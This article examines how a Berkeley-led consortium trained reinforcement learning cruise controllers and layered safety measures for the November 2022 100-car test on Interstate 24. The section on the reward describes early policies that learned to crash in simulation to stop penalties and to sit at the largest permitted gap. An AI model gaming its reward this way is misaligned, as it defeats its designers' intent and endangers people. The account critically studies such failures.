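# How Alexandre Bayen's group handled safety when deploying reinforcement learning controllers in real traffic

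## The Nashville road test and its safety problem

The MegaVanderTest was a traffic experiment on Interstate 24 (I-24), southeast of Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and car makers, sent 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour to smooth the flow of traffic around them. In most of the cars, a neural network chose the speed. Members of Alexandre Bayen's team at the University of California, Berkeley, had trained it in a simulator using reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Bayen, an engineering professor, co-leads the consortium.

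The automation controlled only speed and following distance. A driver steered each car and switched on the experimental system after reaching the assigned lane. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, count 97 Nissan Rogues in the fleet; the other three cars came from Toyota and Cadillac. The cars began leaving a parking lot near the freeway at 6:00 so that all 100 would be driving by 7:30, and then looped for about two hours. The organisers split them between two overlapping routes because a single loop would probably have filled an exit ramp and backed traffic up onto the freeway.

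The learned controller ran on the main fleet only from Wednesday to Friday of the test week, according to the log in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024). On Monday, more than 80 Nissans ran their factory cruise control while five ran the learned controller. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars ran the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 ran it on Friday.

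### Stop-and-go waves

A stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam, is a slowdown that travels backward through dense traffic without any obstacle causing it. One driver brakes a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and cars farther back end up standing still. In *Could Autonomous Cars Be the Solution to Traffic Jams?*, a 2022 interview with the Californian radio station KQED, Bayen and his Berkeley colleague Jonathan Lee agreed with the presenter that people tend to fill any gap that opens ahead of them, and that doing so enlarges the wave.

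A car that keeps more room ahead can absorb part of the slowdown. The space gap is the bumper-to-bumper distance to the car ahead, and the time gap is that distance divided by one's own speed, so 30 metres at 30 m/s is a time gap of one second. Suppose traffic is moving at 15 m/s and the car ahead drops to 5 m/s for four seconds, then speeds up again. A follower who eases off to 10 m/s for those four seconds loses 20 metres of space gap. If the gap was 60 metres, 40 remain, and the driver behind the follower has to slow only to 10 m/s instead of 5. A follower who started with a 20-metre gap would hit the car ahead by slowing that gently, and so has to brake about as hard as that car did.

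The idea had already worked on a closed track. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 22 cars drove around a ring until waves formed, and then one car switched to automatic speed control. With a hand-written controller called FollowerStopper in that car, speed variance fell by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. Moving from the ring to a freeway is a large step, because a freeway adds lane changes, ramps and drivers who aren't part of the experiment.

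### The controller and the Speed Planner

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In the Nashville project, the reward fell as the car and the 24 simulated cars following it used more fuel, with further penalties for harsh acceleration and for gaps that were too short or too long. Training produces the policy, a neural network that turns observations into a command, in this case every tenth of a second.

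On 97 of the 100 cars, the policy adjusted the adaptive cruise control (ACC) instead of commanding the engine or the brakes. ACC is the factory system that holds a set speed, or a set gap when there is a car ahead. The Rogue's ACC offers three gap settings, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. At 15 m/s, the longest setting gives a gap of only 30 metres, so a car that needed more room had to drive more slowly than the traffic in front.

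A car needs information from beyond the range of its own sensors to slow down gently before a wave arrives. The sensors on these models detected a car ahead at up to 80 or 100 metres. The Speed Planner, a program on a central server, supplied the missing information by sending each car a target speed over the mobile network. One of its two sources was INRIX, a commercial traffic-data provider, which gave average speeds for road segments about half a mile long. These figures were updated every minute but were about three minutes old, and in three minutes a car at 30 m/s covers 5.4 kilometres, most of the test stretch. The other source was the test cars, which each reported their speed and position once a second. The program corrected the INRIX figures for their delay, added the finer detail from the cars, and smoothed the result into a profile of target speeds along the road. The cars did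 not communicate directly with one another.

Lee and colleagues make the controller in each car, rather than the server, responsible for safety. This mattered in practice because the server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday.

### Who did what

CIRCLES stands for Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing, where a CAV is a connected and automated vehicle. The project grew out of the ring-track experiment, led by Maria Laura Delle Monache, Benedetto Piccoli, Benjamin Seibold, Jonathan Sprinkle and Daniel Work, and out of Flow, a software package from Bayen's lab at Berkeley that connects traffic simulators to RL. The lab had used Flow to train a controller that reproduced the ring result in simulation. Bayen, Piccoli, Seibold, Sprinkle and Work founded the consortium in 2019, and Delle Monache and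 Lee joined soon after. According to the CIRCLES Consortium's website, Berkeley is the lead institution, the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation are the main funders, and the goal is energy savings of at least 10%.

The research team had more than 60 members by November 2022, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). Kathy Jang, Nathan Lichtlé, Eugene Vinitsky and Adit Shah, all at Berkeley at the time or shortly before, developed the RL controllers. Matthew Bunting and Matthew Nice of Vanderbilt University worked on the hardware and software that connected the policy to the cars. Vanderbilt and the Tennessee Department of Transportation also built I-24 MOTION, the row of 276 roadside cameras that recorded every vehicle on about four miles of the freeway. Seibold's group at Temple University worked on the fuel models. Nissan, Toyota and General Motors supported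 the project, and employees of all three co-wrote the main paper. The team could not make invasive changes to the cars because most of them would later go back to the manufacturer.

Bayen was therefore a co-leader and senior author. He is the last author of both of the 2024 papers, and also of Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024), *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*, which describes how the test was organised. It would be wrong to credit him personally with the individual safety features.

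His public remarks that month were about traffic. On KQED he explained that the team wanted to see "what happens at high concentration", with many cars acting together. Later in the conversation he or Lee contrasted the project with the driverless cars then on trial in San Francisco. Those were mostly about not hitting pedestrians, the speaker said, whereas the freeway test was about thousands of vehicles moving through together. The presenter did not ask about the risk to other drivers on I-24, and neither researcher brought it up. For statements on safety that carry Bayen's name one has to go to the papers, where Lee and colleagues set the controller in each car the goal of improving traffic flow "while ensuring the safety of both the AV and other vehicles around it". (AV is their shorthand for an automated vehicle.)

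### What happened to the traffic

The project's best-known figure, a 9.1% rise in the combined fuel economy of all vehicles, comes from a simulation in which Jang and colleagues replayed a congested drive recorded on I-24 with 4% of the cars under the deployed controller. The gain depends heavily on the scenario. In their comparison of candidate controllers, the deployed one raised average fuel economy from 37.9 to 46.0 miles per gallon in a simulated shock wave (49.2 with a different version of the Speed Planner) and from 33.6 to 34.6 at a simulated bottleneck. It made no difference in free-flowing traffic, which has no waves to damp.

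Nobody can know what Friday's traffic would have done without the test cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a comparison with Monday or a rainy Tuesday to show their effect. Jang and colleagues instead sorted the vehicles in the camera data by their distance behind the nearest car with its controller switched on. Speeds varied less among vehicles close behind such a car than among those farther back. In slower-moving traffic on Friday morning, the joint scatter of speed and acceleration was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres and 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 metres.

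Fuel consumption was also lower close behind the controlled cars, but so was average speed. A slower car generally burns less fuel per second whether or not it burns less per mile, so the lower consumption is weaker evidence than it looks.

The controllers were also off much of the time. Lee and colleagues report that the controller was engaged for 38% of driving on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. They attribute the rise to drivers growing more comfortable and to more reliable delivery of traffic information on Thursday. The second reason is hard to reconcile with their colleagues' log, which records the slow server on Thursday. They also describe, as an anecdote, a wave on Wednesday that shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew again across four inactive ones, and shrank once more at the next active group.

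Members of the team were less guarded in public. Asked on KQED whether the test had shown that the technology could reduce traffic jams, one of the two Berkeley researchers said it had. Work went further while the analysis was still under way, calling it "unquestionable" in Transport Topics' *Experiment Shows AI in Connected Cars Eased Rush Hour Congestion* that such technology can significantly reduce phantom jams at scale. The road data are consistent with a smoothing effect but do not establish its size.

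### The safety problem

The commuters around the test cars had not agreed to take part. Vanderbilt University announced the dates and hours four days ahead in *World’s largest open-track traffic experiment being conducted in Nashville Nov. 14–18* (2022), and said the cars would travel in the normal flow of traffic. The cameras on that stretch of road pick up more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Researchers who want to control the risk usually go to a closed course. Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *I-24 MOTION* that such a site can assure safety because it keeps unpredictable drivers out, but reveals little about real traffic for the same reason. A project on stop-and-go waves needs those drivers because they cause the waves.

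A person steered and the software controlled the speed, so the main hazard was a rear-end collision. The test car might brake too late and hit the car in front, or slow so abruptly that the car behind ran into it. Lane changes add to the difficulty because another driver can move into a long gap and instantly cut it from 60 metres to 20, even when the controller is working correctly.

Engineers often express this danger as the time to collision, which is the space gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives a time to collision of six seconds. This measure does not capture the danger when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s one metre apart, because the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite. A safety rule for following distance has to cover that case as well.

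The safety of a policy trained by RL is harder to check than that of a hand-written rule, because nobody specifies what the network should do in each situation. The network learns to do whatever earns reward in training, and the reward may not capture what its designers meant. Jang and colleagues report that the cars in their first version crashed in simulation because crashing avoided further penalties. A policy that behaves well in simulation can also behave differently in a real car, which has delays and noisy sensors. Researchers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. Jang and colleagues describe the move from software to hardware as "a chief safety issue".

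For FollowerStopper, the hand-written controller, Bayen and several colleagues had published a reachability analysis in 2021, a computation of every state from which a collision could follow. For the RL policy the protection came in layers:

1. The Berkeley team trained the policy in a simulator that replayed real driving from I-24, where a crash harmed nobody.
2. During the development of the controller, fixed limits bounded its acceleration, and a rule called the failsafe replaced the policy's output with full permitted braking when the gap was too short.
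3. On 97 of the cars the policy could change only the set points of the stock ACC, meaning its speed and gap settings, so the manufacturer's own safety functions stayed in operation.
4. Before the test week the team checked the software in the cars against the original network and took the cars onto I-24 for test drives, which exposed numerous bugs.
5. Every car had a trained driver at the wheel.

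## Training in simulation and the limits on gap and acceleration

To build the training simulator, team members drove an instrumented car along a 14.5-kilometre stretch of I-24 at different times of day and logged its speed and its gap to the car ahead. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues trained their controllers on the 60 westbound drives, 772 kilometres in all, because that direction had more congestion (*Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, 2022).

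### The trajectory simulator

The simulated road has one lane. The first car replays one of the drives recorded on I-24, so it brakes as a real driver did. The RL car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers (five in the earliest version) follow the RL car. The simulated drivers obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that computes a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead, and that car's speed. The team set the model's parameters so that below 18 m/s a small disturbance grows as it passes back from car to car. Otherwise, the waves would have died out by themselves and the RL car would have had nothing to smooth.

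The group could instead have simulated the whole freeway, as it had done for a stretch of I-210 in California. Jang and colleagues explain that such a model needs careful calibration of the road, the lane changes and the driving behaviour, and that it runs slowly because hundreds or thousands of vehicles interact. The one-lane simulator takes its waves from recordings, so they don't need calibration. RL also needs a fast simulator, and the 2022 version computed 2,000 steps of a tenth of a second, or 200 seconds of driving, every second. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues trained one controller for 2,500 rounds on random 50-second pieces of four recorded drives, which took about six hours on 90 processors. They kept six other drives for evaluation.

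The simulator relies on simplifications, and some of them matter for safety. The simulated RL car reaches the commanded acceleration instantly, but the team later measured a response lag of about 0.6 seconds on a real Toyota RAV4.

The simulated drivers were also unrealistically good at avoiding collisions. The Intelligent Driver Model in its pure form never produces a collision, and Jang and colleagues added safeguards against the collisions that can arise when a computer advances time in steps. The simulator is therefore poorly suited to revealing rear-end collisions behind the test car.

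The training simulation also had no lane changes. The drivers who collected the data rarely changed lanes, and the team discarded the recorded movements of the cars ahead of them because those contained lane changes. For evaluation only, the team added a model in which other cars cut in and out with probabilities fitted to I-24 data. This was a useful check on fuel savings, which fell from 20% to 15% on the drive most affected by waves, with 4% of cars under control. It was a weaker check on safety because the model only lets a car cut in where the gap will still be safe afterward, so the evaluation, like the training, left out the most dangerous cut-ins.

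### What the reward paid for

Jang and colleagues list the successive versions of the controller and their faults. Version 1 was penalized for fuel use and harsh acceleration and received no positive rewards, so it learned to crash, which stopped the penalties from accumulating. If the penalties averaged one point per step, a car that drove for 500 steps would score −500, while one that crashed after 20 steps would score −20. The cars also opened very large gaps, because hanging back saves fuel.

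Version 2 earned one point for every step it kept driving and lost points whenever its gap was too short or too long. It still crashed, and most of the controllers trained this way made fuel economy worse. The reward formula may explain the crashes, though this is an inference from the arithmetic that the team did not report. The 2022 paper used a reward of the same form with a gap penalty of 2, so a car outside the permitted range scored 1 − 2 = −1 before fuel was counted, and ending the run early would still have avoided further losses.

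The simulated crashes stopped with version 3. Its reward counted the fuel used by the RL car and the 24 cars behind it, while earlier versions had counted only the RL car's fuel. The team also lengthened the horizon, the stretch of driving over which training adds up the reward, and gave the network the recent speeds of the car ahead. A penalty applied whenever one of the fixed rules intervened. Average fuel economy across all the simulated cars rose by 20%, but the RL car now stayed at the largest gap the rules allowed. Version 4 corrected this with a small penalty on the gap, and added target speeds from the Speed Planner as an input. Version 5, the one deployed, no longer controlled acceleration directly.

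Version 3 changed so much at once that these results don't show which change stopped the crashes. None of the reward formulas contains a term for a collision, so safety enters only through the penalty on gaps. That penalty was large. In the weights that Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues give for an acceleration-based controller, a step outside the permitted range is penalized 0.6, compared with 0.18 for a step of full braking. The penalty was meant to keep the policy from relying on the fixed rules to correct its actions.

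### The fixed rules

The policy could output an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s², a range that Jang and colleagues say they chose for comfort. At −3 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. Two fixed rules could override the policy within that range.

The gap-closing rule makes the car accelerate at 1.5 m/s² when the space gap exceeds the larger of 120 metres and the distance the car travels in six seconds. The limit is therefore 120 metres at speeds up to 20 m/s and 180 metres at 30 m/s. The rule is mainly there to prevent the controller from learning to stop on the freeway, which would otherwise save the most energy because a stationary car burns very little fuel.

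The failsafe takes priority over the gap-closing rule. It applies the full −3 m/s² when the space gap falls to

6 × [own speed × (1 + 4/30) + 1 − leader's speed]

or less, with speeds in metres per second and the gap in metres. This is a time-to-collision rule with a limit of six seconds, except that it exaggerates the car's own speed by about 13% plus 1 m/s. Without the exaggeration, the rule would never act between two cars at equal speeds, however close they were. At equal speeds *v* the formula reduces to 0.8*v* + 6 metres.

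| Own speed | Leader's speed | Failsafe brakes at or below | Gap used up in slowing to the leader's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 14 m | none |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m | none |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 90 m | 17 m |
| 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 210 m | 150 m |

The last column assumes that the brakes respond instantly and the leader holds its speed. Under those assumptions, the rule always leaves enough room. Braking at 3 m/s² to eliminate a closing speed of *d* m/s shortens the gap by *d*²/6 metres, and the failsafe acts while the gap is at least 6*d* metres. The braking distance is smaller than that gap for any closing speed below 36 m/s, and the simulator capped speeds at 35 m/s. This reasoning fails if the leader brakes harder than 3 m/s² or another driver cuts in at a gap below the threshold.

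The danger of a cut-in depends partly on the other car's speed. If an RL car is travelling at 30 m/s and another car moves in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the failsafe brakes for about half a second, slows the RL car by 1.4 m/s and returns control to the policy. If the other car is travelling at only 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 17 metres while the RL car slows to match its speed. The RL car just avoids a collision in the simulator, but with a delay of 0.6 seconds the gap shrinks by another 6 metres and the cars collide unless the driver brakes harder.

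Braking at 4.5 m/s² would avoid that collision by about 3 metres, but published accounts of the controller in the team's first road test differ on its acceleration range. The 2022 paper gives −4.5 to 2.6 m/s², while *From Sim to Real* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024), a longer account, gives −3 to 1.5 m/s².

### How much the failsafe was meant to do

Two papers describe the same failsafe differently. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues write that it "enforces safe following distances and prevents collisions", but also that they chose its numbers heuristically. Jang and colleagues call the fixed rules a "soft constraint" on safety and say they chose the coefficients empirically, by checking that the formula gave a reasonable gap at 30 m/s. They add that the failsafe operated in simulation to improve training, and that the cars had many other failsafes on the road. All six people who wrote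 the first paper, including Bayen, also co-wrote the second.

The weaker description fits the evidence better. Once the override triggers, the policy's output has no effect, but a rule tuned on one example, in a simulator where brakes act instantly, cannot by itself prevent collisions on a freeway. Even the first paper notes that the team adds a separate safety layer when it deploys the controller.

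An acceleration-based controller needs such a layer more than most because, as Lee and colleagues explain, it has to ignore the car's own acceleration commands, including any from the onboard safety systems. They describe the basic controller as collision-free, assuming accelerations are "actuated perfectly", and they add a recovery mode for after another driver cuts in.

### The four-car road test

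Before the MegaVanderTest, the team tested an early acceleration-based RL controller on I-24 with four automated RAV4s and seven human-driven cars. The controller took into account only its own car's fuel use and received no input from the Speed Planner. The team made three trips on the morning of 6 August 2021. Police helped the eleven cars merge with no other vehicles between them, and other drivers then cut in and out.

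The preparation exposed a fault that had not appeared in simulation. *From Sim to Real* reports that at high speed, with a gap above about 150 metres, the policy slowed down when it should have caught up. Training had penalised gaps above 120 metres so effectively that the car stopped reaching them, and the network gradually lost whatever sensible behaviour it had learned for them. On a real road, such gaps appear suddenly when the vehicle ahead changes lanes, and the radar also reports 250 metres whenever it loses that vehicle on a bend.

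The team patched this with a hand-written formula that blended the policy's output into a steady acceleration of 0.75 m/s² as the gap passed 120 metres. Accelerating steadily towards a car that the radar can't see is also dangerous, so the team capped the speed at 35 m/s and added a filter that treated the leader as stationary and moved towards full braking when the car was less than 6.5 seconds from it. The result then passed through FollowerStopper, the hand-written controller from the ring-track experiment, which could lower the commanded speed.

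Tests of the patched controller went from software to road in stages:

- In a robotics simulator with different vehicle dynamics, it followed a car that started and stopped abruptly.
- On a real car, it followed a "ghost", a leader that existed only in the data, so that a failure would end in a virtual crash.
- A passenger read its commands aloud to a driver, who carried them out or refused them.
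- It then drove the car itself on a fast road with little traffic.

On the day of the test, the team told drivers to switch the controller off if they had any doubt about it. Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge that full safety is hard to guarantee in real conditions, and report that all runs went safely and smoothly.

### The case for a small sim-to-real gap

To compare the simulator with the road, the team simulated a car running the controller behind the recorded trajectory of the vehicle that an automated RAV4 had followed in the road test. The simulated car's speed closely matched the RAV4's, and both kept a time gap of roughly three seconds, with differences around cut-ins and cut-outs. The team concluded that the sim-to-real gap was low, and Jang and colleagues later cited the test in calling it minimal.

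The match in time gap is stronger evidence than the match in speed. Any car that follows a leader without hitting it or falling far behind must drive at nearly the leader's speed, whatever its controller, but a different controller could have settled at a time gap of one second or five. The match in time gap is good evidence that the software was connected correctly and that the real car's lag did not disrupt ordinary following.

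The comparison is weakest for cut-ins, where a collision is most likely. The simulated car is never in quite the same place as the real one, so the team had to decide how much room a cut-in would leave it. They assumed the same timing and spacing as on the road, and enlarged the simulated gap where the cut-in would otherwise have been harsher than the real one. This is sensible for comparing fuel use, but it removes some of the situations that would matter in a safety test. There was also little congestion that day, which the team regretted, so there were few of the waves that the controller was supposed to handle.

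The test was also small. Four cars each made three trips of 14.5 kilometres, for a total of 174 kilometres. When no crash occurs in *n* kilometres, the usual 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/*n*, which here is one crash every 58 kilometres, far above the rate for ordinary drivers. A safe outcome also reflects the hand-written patches, FollowerStopper and an alert driver, so it is weak evidence about the policy alone. The deployed controller worked through the stock cruise control of a different model of car, so even the good match in following distance does not directly apply to it.

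### Varying the simulated physics

The replay compares one simulator with one morning on the road. Another approach is to assume that the simulator is wrong and train the policy for a range of possible errors. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines domain randomization as randomly changing the simulator's physical parameters at the start of each training episode. A policy that does well across all of these settings is more likely to do well in real conditions.

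Bayen's lab had done something similar before 2022. Jang and colleagues mention an earlier project that added artificial sensor noise during training before moving a policy to a small-scale model road. For I-24, the team varied the traffic by using different recorded drives, but it gave every simulated driver the same parameters and had the RL car always respond instantly.

Recent work varies those things. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of tests for traffic-light control, draws new values for the simulated drivers' headway, minimum gap, acceleration, braking and vehicle length in each episode. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the mass, drag and thrust of racing drones and delays their commands by up to 40 milliseconds. Its policies then flew real drones without further training. The lag on the RAV4 was fifteen times that maximum delay.

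Han and Feng (2026) provide the closest comparison with the Nashville controller in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. In one of their tasks, an automated car must damp speed oscillations while keeping a measure of safety cost within a limit of 20. A policy trained under a single set of conditions averaged just within the limit in training, at 19.3, but reached 31.0 in new conditions. Domain randomization lowered the latter to 21.6, still over the limit. Their own method, which estimates the conditions while driving and acts more cautiously until the estimate is good, averaged 16.8.

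These figures show that a policy can meet a safety limit in the simulator where it was trained and exceed the limit by half when conditions change. Han and Feng simulated the new conditions too, so the figures don't show how any of the methods would perform on a freeway. Their guarantee also assumes that the real environment lies within the range of conditions used in training. The gaps above 150 metres on I-24 fell outside that range, and varying the car's mass or brake delay would not have produced them. Reproducing them required simulating lane changes and a radar that sometimes lost the car ahead.

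## Control through the stock cruise control, with a driver at the wheel

The controllers in the 2021 road test commanded the car's acceleration directly. In the MegaVanderTest, the policy in almost every car instead adjusted the settings of the factory cruise control, and the manufacturer's software did the braking.

### Acceleration commands or cruise-control settings

Lee and colleagues describe four ways for a computer to control a car's speed. Torque commands would have given the tightest control, but they require such deep access to the car that the team could not have quickly restored it to its factory state. The team tried speed commands early on but dropped them because acceleration commands suited the algorithm designers better. That left acceleration-based and ACC-based control.

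*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes the acceleration-based method on a Toyota RAV4. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, converts the desired acceleration into messages on the car's internal network. The car's ACC unit then selects the brake or the throttle, and Lee and colleagues found no simple formula that predicts the result. Because such a controller overrides the car's own safety commands, the team's hand-written version included a stopping-distance rule that took priority over its other parts.

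When another vehicle cuts in, an acceleration-based controller may brake sharply even if there is plenty of room. The team's recovery mode detects the sudden drop in distance to the vehicle ahead, checks that the new situation is safe, and blends the new command with the previous one. After one cut-in at 65 metres, it softened the braking for 2.9 seconds. The recovery mode makes the ride smoother but adds no protection, because the team designed it on the assumption that the main controller has its own safety measures.

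With ACC-based control, the manufacturer's system already keeps the distance and reacts to cut-ins, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy "does not need to explicitly consider safety". Control is slower and coarser, however, because the policy cannot command a particular amount of braking.

Availability mattered at least as much as safety in the switch to ACC-based control. According to Jang and colleagues, the team switched when it gained access to another car model that supported it, which allowed them to equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few. On the 2023 Nissan Rogue, ACC-based control, the safer of the two methods, was the only one available because the car's internal network prevented the team from injecting commands.

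The two main papers disagree on the number of cars. Jang and colleagues report 100 Nissan Rogues, while Lee and colleagues report 97. The lower figure is more credible because Jang and colleagues also mention Toyotas that ran a different controller during the test.

### What the deployed policy controlled

Version 5, the deployed policy, outputs a speed setting and one of three gap settings. At 30 m/s, the gap settings correspond to about 36, 45 and 60 metres.

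Version 5's only information about the car ahead is a yes-or-no signal for whether the sensors detect a vehicle within about 80 metres. Unlike the earlier versions, it does not receive that car's distance or speed. Its other inputs include the car's own speed and recent motion, the current settings, and target speeds from the Speed Planner. Jang and colleagues removed the distance so that the controller could run on as many car models as possible, because the team could not get radar data from some of them. The policy therefore cannot keep a safe gap by itself and relies on the manufacturer's ACC, which uses its own radar.

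The ACC's factory protections do much more to prevent a collision with the car in front than one with the car behind. If the policy sets the speed too high, the ACC still slows down for the car ahead, but if the policy sets it too low, the ACC slows the car to that speed and the driver behind has to react.

During development, part of the controller drove too slowly in simulation. The deployed policy has one network for speeds below 60 mph and another for speeds above. When the team ran the low-speed network alone in free-flowing traffic, average speed fell from 72 mph to 52 mph, or to 47 mph with another version of the Speed Planner. The high-speed network kept the average at 72 mph. Jang and colleagues discuss the slowdown as a matter of traffic performance, but on a real freeway a car travelling 20 mph slower than its neighbours is also a hazard.

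The team trained the policy with a simulated ACC. They used measurements from a Nissan Leaf to fit one formula for holding a speed and another for holding a gap, and assumed that the formulas were close enough for the other cars. Before fitting, they discarded outliers such as measurements taken around cut-ins, so the simulated ACC may respond to a cut-in quite differently from a real Rogue.

A modeling error matters less here than it would if the policy commanded acceleration directly. A poor model of the ACC can make the policy worse at smoothing traffic, but it does not change how the real ACC brakes. This is the best argument for the ACC-based design, although it does not address needless slowing.

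How the team chose the controller also shows their reliance on the factory system. They compared 12 candidates, each with two versions of the Speed Planner, on fuel economy, traffic throughput and average speed, none of which measures safety.

### The clipping rule

After feedback from drivers, the team added a rule that limits the speed setting. Jang and colleagues present it mainly as a way to make the ride smooth and comfortable. Lee and colleagues say it was for safety and social acceptability, particularly because the policy had no information about the distance to the vehicle ahead.

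The rule first limits the setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. It then limits the result to between 20 and 73 mph, which allows driving slightly above the 70 mph speed limit.

| Average speed | Policy's output | Range in the first step | Final setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 60 mph | 25 to 45 mph | 45 mph |
| 70 mph | 30 mph | 55 to 75 mph | 55 mph |
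| 70 mph | 80 mph | 55 to 75 mph | 73 mph |
| 10 mph | 5 mph | −5 to 15 mph | 20 mph |
| 10 mph | 60 mph | −5 to 15 mph | 20 mph |

The first step limits sudden changes but does not determine the car's eventual speed. At 40 mph, an output of 60 is reduced to 45, but once the car reaches 45 mph, the upper limit rises to 50. The lower limit gives the driver behind some protection against abrupt slowing, because at 70 mph no output can bring the setting below 55. That limit also falls as the car slows.

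As the last two rows show, the speed setting is always 20 mph when the average speed is 15 mph or lower, because the first step allows at most 20 mph and the second allows no less. In the slowest part of a stop-and-go wave, the policy can therefore change only the gap setting.

A car crawling at 10 mph with its speed set to 20 mph stays behind its leader only because the ACC prioritizes the gap over the set speed. If the ACC failed to detect the leader, the car would speed up towards 20 mph and the driver would have to brake. The clipping rule cannot prevent this because it ignores the distance to the leader, so it can only supplement a working ACC.

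### From the trained network to the car

The team exported the trained neural network to ONNX, a standard file format for such networks, and ran it on a Raspberry Pi in each car. Other software decoded the car's speed and cruise-control settings from the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects the car's electronic modules. A custom circuit board called the mattHAT carried out the neural network's commands.

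The mattHAT can sit between two factory modules, block the messages between them and substitute its own. On the Rogue, where substitution did not work, the board read the messages and electrically imitated presses of the steering-wheel buttons. A short press changed the speed setting by 1 mph and a long press by 5 mph, and another button cycled through the three gap settings. This gave the computer about as much control over a Rogue as a person pressing those buttons. Drivers still had to switch on the ACC by hand.

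The team checked the export by giving the original network and the version in the car's software the same inputs and comparing their outputs. This catches conversion errors, but not wrong inputs or button presses that take effect too late.

The exported neural network could match the original perfectly and still receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, the simulator provides a car's exact acceleration, but the team did not read acceleration from the Rogue's onboard network and had to estimate it from the change in speed over 0.4 seconds. An error of 0.1 m/s in one of the two speeds shifts that estimate by 0.25 m/s².

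The team looked for such problems during the test drives on I-24, with a laptop connected to the running system. Jang and colleagues write that the validation tools served to "guarantee and test for safety", but they leave most of the methods to future papers. They also do not report how many drives the team made or what counted as a pass, so "guarantee" is too strong.

During the test week, the system defaulted to ordinary ACC if a driver switched it on away from the highway. Staff at the headquarters also checked the status of each car's equipment before it left, and could update its software over Wi-Fi in the parking lot.

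### Faults during the test week

From Monday to Thursday, a small group of cars tested newer software while most of the fleet ran an established version or stayed parked. Jang and colleagues logged the faults.

| Day | Cars trying newer software | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | ACC settings took effect late; Speed Planner data were missing or stuck at default values; the direction check was unreliable; the speed setting defaulted to 59 mph at a full stop |
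| Tuesday | 8 | None logged |
| Wednesday | 10 | The software mistook some eastbound locations for westbound; the server was offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | 10 | The server responded slowly or not at all |
| Friday | None; the whole fleet ran the final version | None logged |

Comparing network outputs does not test for Monday's delay, which arose between the policy's output and the car's response. The default values from the Speed Planner were a different kind of failure. A neural network converts them into speed settings just as it does real measurements, so the car can appear to work normally while responding to traffic conditions that do not exist.

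The 59 mph default was potentially the most dangerous fault. A high speed setting has no immediate effect while the ACC detects a stationary car ahead, but if that car changes lanes or the sensors lose it, the ACC can accelerate to 59 mph. The team added new clipping logic on Tuesday, and the published rule would hold the setting at 20 mph in a car that is barely moving. Jang and colleagues don't say that the new logic was a response to this fault, though the timing suggests it. Lee and colleagues add that the average speed in the rule leaves out readings of zero. Neither paper explains what happens when all ten readings from the last second are zero.

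The direction check was meant to restrict the controller to the congested westbound side. The first version tested whether the car's latitude was increasing, since westbound traffic there heads northwest. In standing traffic, small GPS errors could make the latitude appear to fall, and the software would then classify the car as not travelling west. This made the check least reliable in the congestion the controller was designed to treat. The final version compared the car's position with a map of the westbound road and took a vote over the ten latest comparisons. Wednesday's fault could instead activate the controller in eastbound cars, which should have been using ordinary ACC.

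The server failed on Thursday because the computation needed for one of the Speed Planner's database queries grew rapidly. Ten cars ran a trial fix that day while more than 80 ran the faulty version. On Friday the whole fleet used stored results, which made the queries more than 100 times faster. Running the fleet with this fault was defensible only because the server was not responsible for keeping the cars apart.

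None of these faults is attributed in the log to what the network had learned. They appear to have come from the data, connections and code around it, which had already been through simulation and test drives. The factory ACC limited their effects because it kept controlling the gap when a target speed or direction reading was wrong.

The trial groups were a sensible precaution, but the team moved fast. They set a "controller freeze" before the test, after which they would make no substantial changes to the controllers, but the surrounding software kept changing. The new clipping logic first ran on eight cars on Tuesday, a day before the learned controller went out on more than 80. Those eight cars also drove in weather that kept the main fleet parked. Jang and colleagues later use Tuesday as a baseline day with no automated vehicles, which contradicts their own log.

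### The drivers and the incident record

Of the 702 people who answered the consortium's call for drivers, 308 passed its clearance and 170 attended an in-person training session. They included college students, security guards, delivery drivers and relatives of team members. When a driver wanted a break, another took over, so that the number of cars on the road stayed close to 100.

The training covered the assigned routes and lanes and when to switch on the experimental system. Both main papers refer readers to Ameli and colleagues' article on the test's organisation for details. *Control of multi-agent systems* classifies the cars as level 2 on the industry's scale of automation. Level 2 normally means that the car controls both steering and speed under the driver's constant supervision, so the label overstates what was automated here.

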